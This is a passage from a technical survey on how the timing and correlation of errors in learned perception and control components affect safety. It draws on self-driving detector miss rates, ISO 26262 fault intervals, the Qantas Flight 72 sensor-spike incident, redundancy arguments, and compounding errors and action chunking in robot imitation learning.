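| Frames in which the detector missed the car | 5.2% | 4.5% |
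| Miss rate after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

Weighting the two cases by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per approach, or about one in 10,000. If the car meets a stationary vehicle every 500 metres, this is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or roughly one every 5,000 kilometres.

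No one would accept this crash rate on the road, but it is only an upper bound. Salay and colleagues counted every approach with 14 missed frames as a crash and assumed a stationary car at every intersection. About 89 percent of the bound comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. They had only 67 frames from these scenes, so they had to allow for a much higher miss rate than they measured. Testing more crowded scenes might lower the bound considerably.

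In another respect, the bound may be too low, because the calculation treats each missed frame as independent of the others. Salay and colleagues say this is wrong for unusual-looking cars, which the detector is likely to keep missing once it has missed them, and without this assumption the bound could be far higher.

### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the fault tolerant time interval to measure how long a car can withstand an error. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the standard's definition as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react to it within that time.

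A manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments separates the maximum time to detect a fault from the reaction that puts the system into a safe state. In the example of the stationary car, if a fault interrupts braking at the worst moment, the interval is 0.48 seconds. If detection takes the maximum of 0.3 seconds, 0.18 seconds remain to start braking again.

*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how. The 2024 paper adds that engineers currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when a hazardous event begins.

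For a detector, the interval works much like a cap on consecutive errors, and it doesn't specify how long the car needs to recover before the next error. The plant with one number, for example, has an interval of a little over three steps, but three misses, one hit and three more misses take it past its boundary. An interval is enough for a fault that persists until something detects it, but a detector's errors can start and stop many times during one approach.

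The definition also begins with a fault, and a neural network can miss a pedestrian without any part of the car being faulty. Other standards deal with this problem. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare several of them:

- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, including those from the limitations of sensors and machine learning, although it doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks.
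- ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine-learning components in vehicles and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data.
- UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, identifies problems specific to neural networks and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously.

The comparison checks the standards against five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. None of the five concerns the order or spacing of errors. This suggests that error sequences are not among the standards' main categories, though the standards may still mention them.

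Pavlitska and colleagues also apply the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 to a perception network. For objects that the network fails to detect in unfamiliar conditions, the resulting safety goal is "reliable detection" in diverse and previously unseen situations. To test a detector against that goal, an engineer must first decide in how many frames it may miss an object. A derivation like the one for the stationary car could supply that number and form part of the justification that UL 4600 requires.

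### How long current detectors miss objects

Some recent detectors can miss a vehicle for much longer than 14 frames. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) tested three systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public sets of driving recordings. In one Argoverse 2 recording, BEVFusion, which combines LiDAR and camera data, missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames at 10 frames a second.

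In a nuScenes recording, the detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames. The labelled frames are half a second apart, so this gap lasted about 19 seconds. These labels are too sparse to check a 14-frame (1.4-second) limit, since a dangerous gap of that length would cover only two or three labelled frames.

These two cases are weak evidence of how often long gaps occur. They also depend on what counts as a miss. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if no detection lies within 2 metres of its centre, but they acknowledge that a real planner might cope well with a detection 2.1 metres off.

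Most missed objects in the study also mattered little. Kaul and colleagues calculated the hardest braking the vehicle would have needed at any moment while each object was missed. On nuScenes, this was below 2 metres per second squared for 70 to 84 percent of missed objects. Even among the missed cars that seemed to require hard braking, about 90 percent were outside the vehicle's path. A useful specification would therefore count only missed objects that the vehicle might hit, and would need a map or a prediction of the vehicle's route to identify them.

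All three systems produce a list of objects for a separate planner. A model that converts camera images directly into steering and braking may not produce such a list, so there would be no missed frames to count. An engineer could still use the 0.48-second limit for interruptions in the model's braking. The additional nine frames would not apply, because they depend on a separate tracker.

Detectors also report objects that aren't there, and the duration of these errors matters too. Kaul and colleagues calculate the speed a car would lose by multiplying the average braking a phantom object would require by the time it persists. One phantom required only gentle braking of 1.46 metres per second squared but lasted 24 frames, or 12 seconds, so the car would lose 17.5 metres per second. Another required braking of 6.4 metres per second squared but lasted only three frames, so the car would lose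 9.5 metres per second.

Phantom objects make it harder to tolerate missed frames. A tracker that keeps a real car on the map through eight missed frames will also keep a phantom there for eight frames after the detector stops reporting it. If the designer extends this period to cover longer gaps, the vehicle will also brake longer for phantoms. Making the vehicle wait before braking, as Uber did, delays its response to real objects. A limit on missed frames therefore needs a matching limit on phantoms, and the engineer has to check both with the same tracker settings.

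## How correlated errors break the assumptions

The limit of 13 missed frames protects a car approaching a stationary vehicle only while its detector stays within that limit. Whether it does depends on how the misses cluster as well as how many there are. Errors are correlated if one error makes others more likely. A learned component's errors can be correlated over time or with the errors of other components.

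Errors are correlated over time because their cause, such as fog or an odd-looking car, often lasts longer than a single step. They are also correlated between components that share training data, hardware or operating conditions. Two detectors that learned from the same images, use the same camera or drive through the same rain may miss the same pedestrian at the same step.

### What correlation leaves intact

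Correlated errors can invalidate the claim that a component will keep to its (m, k) limit, though not a proof that the plant is safe under that limit, because the proof covers every permitted sequence. Engineers often support the claim about the component by measuring an error rate and calculating how rarely errors would bunch together by chance. This calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next, which is false when errors are correlated over time. Gujarati and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate how long a loop runs before it breaks its limit, and *The missing link* makes it to turn a detector's miss rate into a crash probability. Correlation between components breaks a different assumption, that engineers can multiply the error rates of two components to find how often both are wrong.

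A safety proof can also leave out some combinations of errors. In *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues assume that the rest of the car works as designed, and that once the detector finds the stationary vehicle, the car also gets its position and speed right. Rain could violate several of these assumptions at once. Salay and colleagues note that rain is more likely to obscure the view when the road is slippery. The detector may therefore miss the vehicle in more frames when the car can tolerate fewer misses.

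### Errors that persist from one step to the next

The simplest model of correlation over time has two states, correct and wrong. A wrong output follows a correct one with probability a and another wrong one with probability b. Piazzoni and colleagues used this kind of model to make a vehicle disappear from a car's list of objects.

The long-run error rate is p = a/(a + 1 − b), and a run of errors lasts 1/(1 − b) steps on average. If a and b are equal, the errors are independent.

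Suppose, for illustration, that a component is wrong at 1 percent of steps and runs at 10 steps a second. A run of five or more errors begins when five wrong outputs follow a correct one. If errors are independent, the chance of this at any step is 0.99 × 0.01⁵, or about one in ten billion. At 10 steps a second, such a run would occur about once every 32 years of continuous operation.

Suppose that an error persists to the next step with probability 0.8. To keep the error rate at 1 percent, a, the probability of an error after a correct step, has to be about 0.002. A run of errors then begins every 50 seconds on average, and the chance that it lasts at least five steps is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. The component therefore has a run of five or more errors about every two minutes.

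A run of at least r errors begins on average once every 1/(p(1 − b)bʳ⁻¹) steps. The table applies this formula to several values of b, with the error rate p fixed at 1 percent.

| Chance that an error persists | Average run | Time between runs of 5 or more | Time between runs of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1.01 steps | 32 years | never in practice |
| 0.1 | 1.1 steps | 31 hours | never in practice |
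| 0.5 | 2 steps | 5 minutes | 4 months |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 2 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 2.5 minutes | 12 minutes |

Even weak correlation makes the estimate badly wrong. When b is 0.1, nine in ten errors still end after one step, but runs of five errors occur every 31 hours instead of every 32 years.

At a fixed error rate, correlation makes runs of errors longer but less frequent. Independent errors would interrupt this component about every 10 seconds, compared with every 50 seconds when b is 0.8. A plant that fails after a single error would therefore be better off with correlated errors. But weakly-hard limits are meant for plants that easily survive isolated errors and are endangered by long runs.

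To measure b, an engineer needs recordings in their original order, because testing a detector on shuffled images gives the same 1 percent for every row of the table.

The two-state model gives an error the same chance of ending after one step as after a hundred, but real causes don't behave like that. Glare may last until the road bends, and a detector that can't recognise an unusual vehicle may not recognise it at any distance.

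### Cars that the detector never sees

Salay and colleagues' calculation for a stationary car shows how much an unusual vehicle can matter. With independent misses at their rate of 6.7 percent for uncrowded scenes, the chance of at least 14 missed frames out of 55 comes from a binomial distribution:

P(14 or more) = Σ C(55, l) × 0.067ˡ × 0.933⁵⁵⁻ˡ, for l from 14 to 55

Here C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of 55. The sum is 1.15 in 100,000.

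Two detectors with the same average miss rate can differ greatly in how likely they are to miss a car 14 or more times. Suppose, as a hypothetical calculation rather than a finding from the paper, that 1 percent of cars are missed in every frame and the other 99 percent are missed in only 5.8 percent of frames, which keeps the average at 6.7 percent. The chance of 14 or more misses falls to about 2 in a million for the other cars but rises to 100 percent for the cars that are always missed. Overall, the chance is just over 1 in 100, nearly 900 times the figure for independent misses.

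With a stationary car every 500 metres, the moving car would meet one that it never detects about every 50 kilometres. It would not brake for that car unless another sensor detected it, so crashes could be far more frequent than Salay and colleagues' cautious bound of one every 5,000 kilometres.

The test could not easily have revealed a group of cars that the detector always misses. The detector missed the car ahead in about 77 of 1,479 uncrowded frames. If 1 percent of the frames had shown cars it could never detect, they would account for about 15 of those misses, and the total could have been the same. The original estimate would stay roughly the same only if such cars were much rarer than 1 in 100,000.

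A less extreme group can have nearly the same effect on the calculation. Suppose 5 percent of cars are each missed in one frame out of five, at random. About 20 percent of approaches to those cars would then contain 14 or more misses, which is again about 1 in 100 approaches overall. But the misses would usually be scattered, and the tracker drops a car only after nine in a row. That would happen in about 1 in 50,000 approaches to these cars. The frame count therefore gives almost the same figure for a serious danger as for one that the tracker nearly removes.

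Salay and colleagues, who themselves warn that independence fails for unusual cars, conclude that typical and unusual cars need different formulas.

### Qantas Flight 72

In 2008, closely spaced sensor errors on an airliner led to injuries to more than a hundred people. Engineers had designed the software, which did not use a trained model, to tolerate wrong sensor values, but it failed because of how those values were spaced.

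On 7 October, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when the Airbus A330 suddenly pitched nose down. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011). The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries.

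The aircraft's flight computers were reacting to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wings lose lift, so the computers push the nose down. Three separate units measured the angle, and the computers processed their values as follows:

1. Compare the three values 25 times a second.
2. Normally, use the average of units 1 and 2.
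3. If either of these strays too far from the middle value of the three, ignore the current values and use the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
4. If a unit's value stays wrong for more than a second, reject that unit for the rest of the flight.
5. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the next values from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with the third.

A brief spike from unit 1 had no effect, and neither did further spikes that began and ended within the 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as real. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first dive with a true angle of 2.3 degrees and a false one of 50.6, which gave the computers an average of about 26. The computers commanded the nose down, and the captain's controls could not override them for about 1.8 seconds.

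The filter had handled many other bursts. It removed nearly all the spikes on this flight, and in 2006 the same unit had produced spikes for half an hour with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. The ATSB found that Airbus had known spikes could occur on many flights but had expected very few on any one flight.

If spikes had been that rare and independent, the weakness would hardly have mattered. If two half-second spikes occurred at random times in a ten-hour flight, the chance of the dangerous spacing would be roughly 1 in 36,000. But on Flight 72 the spikes had a common cause. Unit 1 was apparently attaching the labels of some measurements to the values of others. Once this started, it continued until someone switched the unit off, and each new spike made the dangerous spacing more likely to occur.

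A window limit could have expressed the danger, though not very precisely. At 25 samples a second, 1.2 seconds is 30 samples, so a limit of one wrong sample in any 31 would rule out the dangerous spacing. It would also forbid a harmless two-sample spike. Such a specification would have been useful mainly for raising the question of whether a faulty unit could break the limit.

The 1.2-second rule came from a redesign to handle correlated sensor errors. The sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage, so a sideways airflow could distort both. In a test flight in 1991, both were temporarily wrong, and an earlier version of the software rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus changed the software to prevent this. When it assessed the new version's safety, it considered two units being wrong at once but didn't identify the danger of repeated spikes from a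 single unit.

Backup computers didn't prevent a second dive, because they used the same rules. Each primary flight computer also had a command channel and a monitoring channel. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. The channels disagreed briefly during the first dive, but only because they sampled the data at slightly different times. That disagreement caused computer 2 to take over from computer 1 in controlling the elevators, the surfaces that control pitch. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft pitched down again.

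This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, so the average rate met the certification rules for hazards of this severity. Airbus has since changed the software, and the ATSB (2011) says that wrong data from any one unit can't affect it now.

### Redundant components and common causes

Engineers often add a second component to catch the errors of the first. If each is wrong once in 1,000 steps and their errors are independent, both are wrong in the same step once in a million steps. Flight 72 shows one way independence can fail, which is that two pieces of software written from the same specification can contain the same mistake.

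Teams working separately can also make similar mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which they ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program, written independently at two universities from the same requirements. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

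Assuming that errors are independent is attractive for self-driving cars because it greatly reduces the amount of testing. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than their figure for human drivers. Testing a whole car to that standard would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles. They propose sensing every object with at least two independent subsystems, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough.

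Independence reduces the testing required because the probability of a joint failure is the product of the individual failure probabilities. If each of two independent subsystems fails in one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Each subsystem therefore needs only tens of thousands of hours of testing.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the chance of a joint failure to be up to c times the product of the separate chances. This allowance is fairly easy to accommodate if c is modest. With c at 100, for example, each subsystem has to be ten times as reliable as it would under perfect independence, failing in no more than one hour out of about 316,000.

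Establishing c is harder. Engineers could count how often both subsystems fail together, but at the target rate that happens once in a billion hours, and the method was meant to avoid such a long test. They could instead measure c on smaller, more frequent errors, such as an object missing from one frame, and assume that it also holds for the rare and dangerous ones. They would need to justify that assumption, since the rare errors may have different causes.

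*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) analyses the problem for two neural networks working in parallel. If each has the same small failure probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

p² + ρp

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. When p is small, ρ is roughly the share of one network's failures that the other also has. The second term soon dominates, because p² is so much smaller than p.

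*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) argues that independent sensing systems that each fail once every 10,000 hours could together go 10 million hours between failures. The table uses this target as a test case, applying the formula to two such systems and treating each hour as one trial.

| Correlation between failures | Hours between joint failures |
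|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 9 million |
| 0.01 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

The target allows only a little correlation. If the systems share roughly one failure in a thousand, they fall slightly short of it.

Correlated errors can also undermine redundancy within a single image. Fränzle and Hein argue in *Safer Than Perception* that a driving decision can be more reliable than the detections behind it, because errors often don't change the decision. A car that has to steer around an obstacle doesn't need to detect every part of it or know exactly what it is. Suppose the obstacle covers five cells of the car's map and each cell has a one in three chance of appearing empty. The car's chance of missing the whole obstacle is 1 in 243 if these errors are independent, but one in three if the cells always fail together, for example because of glare.

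But before pulling out, the car also has to check that the oncoming lane is clear, and missing even one approaching vehicle can cause a crash. If three vehicles are approaching and the detector misses each of them 10 percent of the time, independent errors give a 27 percent chance of missing at least one. If the detector always misses either all three or none, the chance is 10 percent. So an engineer can't assume that independence is the optimistic case for every decision.

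### Different sensors and known causes

Redundancy still has some use despite these calculations. Designers can recover some of the lost independence by choosing components that fail for different reasons, or by doing the calculation separately for each cause of failure.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that it is foggy for 1 percent of driving time. Each of two camera-based detectors misses half of pedestrians in fog and about 0.5 percent in clear weather, so each misses 1 percent on average. In any given weather, their errors are independent.

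Multiplying the averages suggests that both miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 times. The correct figure is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.00505² = 0.0025

or about once in 400 times. Nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog.

Replacing one camera with a radar that is unaffected by fog returns the chance of a joint miss to 1 in 10,000, even though the radar also misses 1 percent of pedestrians. This improvement applies only to fog. If both networks learned from data with no pedestrians in wheelchairs, for instance, they might both fail to recognise one, and a different sensor would not necessarily help.

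Calculating separately for each kind of weather also helps when misses are correlated over time. At 10 steps a second, if misses are independent within each kind of weather, one of these camera-based detectors would begin a run of five or more misses about every six seconds in fog and about once in 970 years in clear weather. The overall miss rate of 1 percent doesn't show this difference. An engineer who has the separate figures might decide that the car shouldn't drive in fog, or should slow down until it can tolerate longer runs.

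*The missing link* builds this kind of separation into its safety argument. Salay and colleagues divide a driving situation by the conditions that affect perception and allow a different formula for each. For example, if raindrops disturb a car's measurements of an oncoming vehicle's position, they consider it reasonable to treat the errors as independent once the calculation accounts for the rain. But if the vehicle's paint reflects the sensor's signal badly, the problem affects every measurement, so the errors remain dependent.

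They suggest taking the frequency of each condition from outside sources, such as weather records for rain and sales figures for the colours and shapes of vehicles. To find the conditions, they point to CV-HAZOP, a method in which analysts apply a list of guide words to each part of a computer-vision process to identify how something could disturb it. The resulting list of conditions can miss a cause nobody has thought of, and errors from that cause will still be correlated.

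Engineers who can't show that errors are independent can assume that the errors are dependent. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) consider a car that repeatedly estimates its distance to an obstacle. If it overestimates the distance every time, it brakes too late. They say that engineers making a safety case should assume that one overestimate makes others more likely, unless they have strong arguments to the contrary.

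Assuming nothing about how errors are grouped is the safer choice for a run of errors, but it can make the average error rate almost worthless as evidence. For a detector that misses a stationary car in 6.7 percent of frames, the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is 1.15 in 100,000 if the misses are independent, but could be as high as 55 × 0.067/14, or 26 percent, if they can be grouped in any way. To justify a figure near the lower one, an engineer needs evidence of how the misses are grouped, including how often the detector encounters a car it can't detect at all.

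## Robots: mistakes that bring on further mistakes

Fog and glare can cause a robot's errors to cluster, but one error can also lead to the next. Suppose a trained model controls a robot arm, and one wrong command moves the gripper a few centimetres off course. The next camera image then shows a view that was rare in the training data, so the next command is more likely to be wrong too and may move the gripper further off course.

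Missed deadlines usually don't depend on the plant's state in this way. Whether a control program finishes on time depends mostly on the processor's other work, which doesn't change when the gripper drifts.

This cycle can also occur with a model that only estimates the plant's state. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) simulated an aircraft that uses a version of TaxiNet, the taxiing network described earlier. They calculated which starting positions would lead the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds. By day, most positions near the runway's edge were unsafe, and they suggest that TaxiNet may misjudge the aircraft's position there. At night, the runway lights help the network, and similar positions could be safe. The network's error rate thus depends on the aircraft's position, which depends on the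 network's earlier errors.

### Errors that demonstrations don't show

Many robots learn by imitation. An expert, usually a person operating the robot, demonstrates a task, and a network learns to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The simplest test compares the policy's actions with the expert's on new recordings.

This test can badly underestimate errors, even if the recordings are in their original order, because the recorded robot stays on the expert's path whatever the policy would have done. Suppose the policy is wrong at 1 percent of steps on that path, but in service each error is followed by another with probability 0.9. In the two-state model from the previous section, a is 0.01 and b is 0.9, but only a can be measured from the recordings. The error rate in service is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or 9 percent. At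 10 steps a second, a run of five or more errors begins about every 17 seconds. An engineer who assumed independent errors at the measured 1 percent rate would expect one every 32 years.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much this can add to the cost of a whole task. Suppose the policy differs from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's total cost is then at most εT² higher than the expert's. If every error affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most εT.

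The table compares the two with a robot that never recovers from an error. Until its first error, the robot has a 0.01 probability of making one at each step. Every step from then on has a loss of 1.

| Steps in the task | Every error affects one step (εT) | Robot never recovers | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

For a task of 100 steps, the bound equals the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. The robot that never recovers does better than the bound, but it is wrong for 37 steps on average instead of one. In 63 percent of tasks it makes an error and stays wrong until the end, so no useful (m, k) limit would hold.

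### Training on the learner's own states

More demonstrations of the same kind don't necessarily help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, using laps driven by a person. The kart kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

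Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing situations:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the machine and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and repeat from step 2.

After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, the original policy often left the character stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so its demonstrations never included that position. DAgger added it to the training data, and the policy learned to free the character.

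Ross and colleagues also give a bound that depends on how easily the expert can correct mistakes. Let u be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches. The total extra cost is then at most uTε. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 5, this bound is 5. If a mistake leaves the robot stuck against an obstacle, u is small because the expert can easily free it. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task whoever takes over, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again εT².

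DAgger requires an expert to judge many situations while a partly trained policy controls the machine. The policy's mistakes are harmless in a game that puts a fallen kart back on the track, but with a real robot, engineers would need a realistic simulator or a person ready to intervene.

### Small errors in continuous commands

The εT² bound counts each action as either right or wrong. This works for pressing a button, but a motor command can take any value in a range, and a network almost never matches the expert's value exactly. Nearly every step therefore counts as an error, which makes the bound useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures the size of the difference from the expert's command and studies how fast it can grow.

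They found that the growth can be exponential even if the plant settles down without any commands. Their proof uses two such plants. For one choice of the plants' parameter, the expert removes a sideways deviation x in one step, with the command −1.4x on one plant and 0.9x on the other.

The demonstrations contain no sideways deviations, so they look the same for both plants, and the learner has to guess a response, ax, to a deviation x. If it copies the expert's other commands correctly, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + a on one plant and by −0.9 + a on the other. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15. On either plant, a deviation then grows more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

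Simchowitz and colleagues prove the following results for a task of H steps. In each case, the expert keeps the plant stable and the learner doesn't know the plant's equations.

| Plant without commands | Learned policy | Demonstrations | Error in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | smooth, reacts only to the current state, with the same randomness in every state | no special coverage | can grow as fast as 1.05ᴴ or faster |
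| may be unstable | any | no special coverage | can grow as fast as 2ᴴ or faster |
| may be unstable | smooth, without randomness | spread out enough around the expert's path | grows at most in proportion to H |

The exponential rates are worst cases, and they apply only until the error reaches a ceiling. Any learner of the stated kind will do this badly on some plants, but that doesn't imply that a typical robot arm behaves this way. The result for unstable plants also requires a state with many numbers, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps. Still, the growth can be severe over long tasks. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

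In a simulation of one of the difficult stable plants, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its deviation in service rose. Even random commands did better than the learned policies. Low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a policy will stay within a limit in service.

The last row of the table suggests collecting more varied demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding small random disturbances to the expert's commands in some demonstrations while recording the commands the expert intended, so the network learns how the expert recovers. The analysis allows the plant to be unstable by itself, but assumes that the expert can stabilise it and that the plant and the policies respond smoothly. On HalfCheetah,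 a simulated running robot with two legs, the method improved performance about as much as repeated rounds of expert corrections.

### Several actions from one observation

Most leading robot policies now predict a chunk, a sequence of actions based on one observation. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before it uses a new observation. In practice, robots usually succeed more often this way, even though they can't correct errors in the meantime.

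Zhang and colleagues prove that chunks can stop errors from compounding under these conditions:

- The plant is stable without feedback, so the effect of a wrong command fades exponentially.
- The policy's commands don't change too sharply with the state.
- The chunk would stabilise the plant as the policy predicts it, even if that prediction is inaccurate.
- The robot carries out enough of each chunk before it looks again. Predicting a long chunk and using only the first action isn't enough.

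The error over the whole task is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts.

A plant described by one number shows why. Suppose it keeps 0.9 of its deviation at each step, and the policy responds to a deviation x with the command 0.2x, which is in the wrong direction. If the policy observes the deviation at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. Now suppose the policy predicts a chunk of commands as if the plant kept only 0.5 of its deviation. The predicted deviation shrinks to 0.7 of its size at each step, and so do the commands. After ℓ steps, the real deviation is 2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.7^ℓ times its starting value.

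| Actions carried out per chunk | Change in deviation per chunk | Change after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.10 | × 304 |
| 3 | × 1.12 | × 8.8 |
| 6 | × 0.95 | × 0.57 |
| 10 | × 0.67 | × 0.09 |

The policy introduces an error each time it observes the state and picks a new chunk of actions, so a longer chunk gives the plant more time to settle between errors. On an unstable plant, such as the one in the earlier sections, a longer chunk is harmful because a deviation keeps growing until the policy corrects it. Zhang and colleagues say that chunking is "not a silver bullet" and that a robot arm usually needs a fast low-level position controller to be stable in the required sense.

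### Do robots recover from a wrong action?

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) checked the stability condition on 12 simulated tasks, such as picking up a can and opening a drawer. The policies included GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA. Goyal added a small error, about as large as the policy's usual errors, to one action and measured how far the robot then departed from an undisturbed run. The robot either continued with the actions already planned or planned again at every step.

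Most measurements were inconclusive, because the change was too small or too uncertain. When the robot continued with its planned actions and the result was clear, the error grew more often than it shrank. Replanning rarely turned growth into clear recovery.

Errors grew fairly slowly. At the median rate in demonstrations, an error would grow by about 24 percent over 24 steps when the robot picks up a can, and by 50 percent when it fits a square nut onto a peg. Goyal found that errors usually grow fastest at first, so a measurement over a few steps can exaggerate the long-run rate.

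These are simulations of single errors, but they cast doubt on an important assumption behind window limits: that a few correct steps make up for a burst. A robot that avoids a new mistake may not be undoing the old one. Before setting a limit, an engineer would therefore need to measure how many steps the robot takes to recover.

Researchers also disagree about why chunks help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 90 simulated tasks. One version chose a new action at every step but based it on an observation from several steps earlier. It did at least as well as chunking, so making fewer separate decisions can't be the main reason chunking helps. Part of the explanation may be that human demonstrators also react late. The researchers found that observations from 10 steps earlier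 predicted the demonstrators' actions better than current ones did.

### One bad inference, fifty bad actions

A limit on errors must specify whether it counts actions or inferences (runs of the network). If one inference issues 50 actions and the robot carries them all out, one bad inference can cause a burst of 50 wrong actions. At 50 actions a second, that burst lasts one second. A (1, 20) limit would allow the burst if it counted inferences, but not if it counted actions.

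Suppose the plant can survive at most 20 wrong actions in a row. If the robot carries out all 50 actions in a chunk, no limit that allows even one bad inference can guarantee safety. The designer has to have the robot execute only 20 actions from each chunk, and then calculate how many good chunks must follow a bad one.

Shorter chunks may make the robot worse at its task. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which robots do best when they carry out a medium number of actions before planning again. They do worse with very few actions and react too slowly with very many.

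Another way to break up the burst is to choose a random delay for each action and take the action from the chunk predicted that many steps earlier. In an experiment by Lazzati and colleagues, this method matched the performance of chunking. If the delay is equally likely to be any of 50 values, each inference supplies one action on average, and a single bad inference causes scattered errors instead of a long burst. The network has to run much more often, though, and glare that lasts for a second could still spoil many inferences in a row.

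### When the next chunk is late

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, can take longer than one control step to run. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) defines the inference delay, d, as the number of control steps that pass while the model computes a chunk of actions.

According to *FutureRTC* (2026), a robot that waits for each new chunk of actions stands still for d steps. If it keeps moving, its first d actions come from the previous chunk (*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, 2026). The movement can then jump where the two chunks meet, because the model based the new chunk on an outdated observation.

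The rest of the old chunk can therefore replace a missing output, as hold and zero can. Suppose a chunk has 50 actions, the robot takes a new observation every 25 steps, and each inference takes 5 steps. The first 5 actions in each chunk are out of date by the time inference finishes, and the robot normally uses the next 25. The remaining 20 are a reserve, so the next chunk can be up to 20 steps late before the robot runs out of actions.

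But if a person reaches into the robot's path just after an observation, the robot may not respond for 30 steps (25 until the next observation and 5 for inference), which is 0.6 seconds at 50 steps a second. Longer chunks make the robot more tolerant of late outputs, but they also make a wrong output last longer.

### Movements the robot can and can't take back

The harm from an error also depends on what the robot is doing. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) points out that a vision error may not matter for a stationary robot but could be catastrophic for a fast drone.

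An arm moving through empty space can tolerate many errors. Suppose it moves at 0.25 metres a second and gets 50 commands a second. One wrong command then takes it at most 5 millimetres off course, and ten in a row take it at most 5 centimetres off. If the nearest obstacle is 20 centimetres away, the arm can still return to its path, so it makes sense to limit the number of errors in any window of steps and require enough correct steps after each burst of errors.

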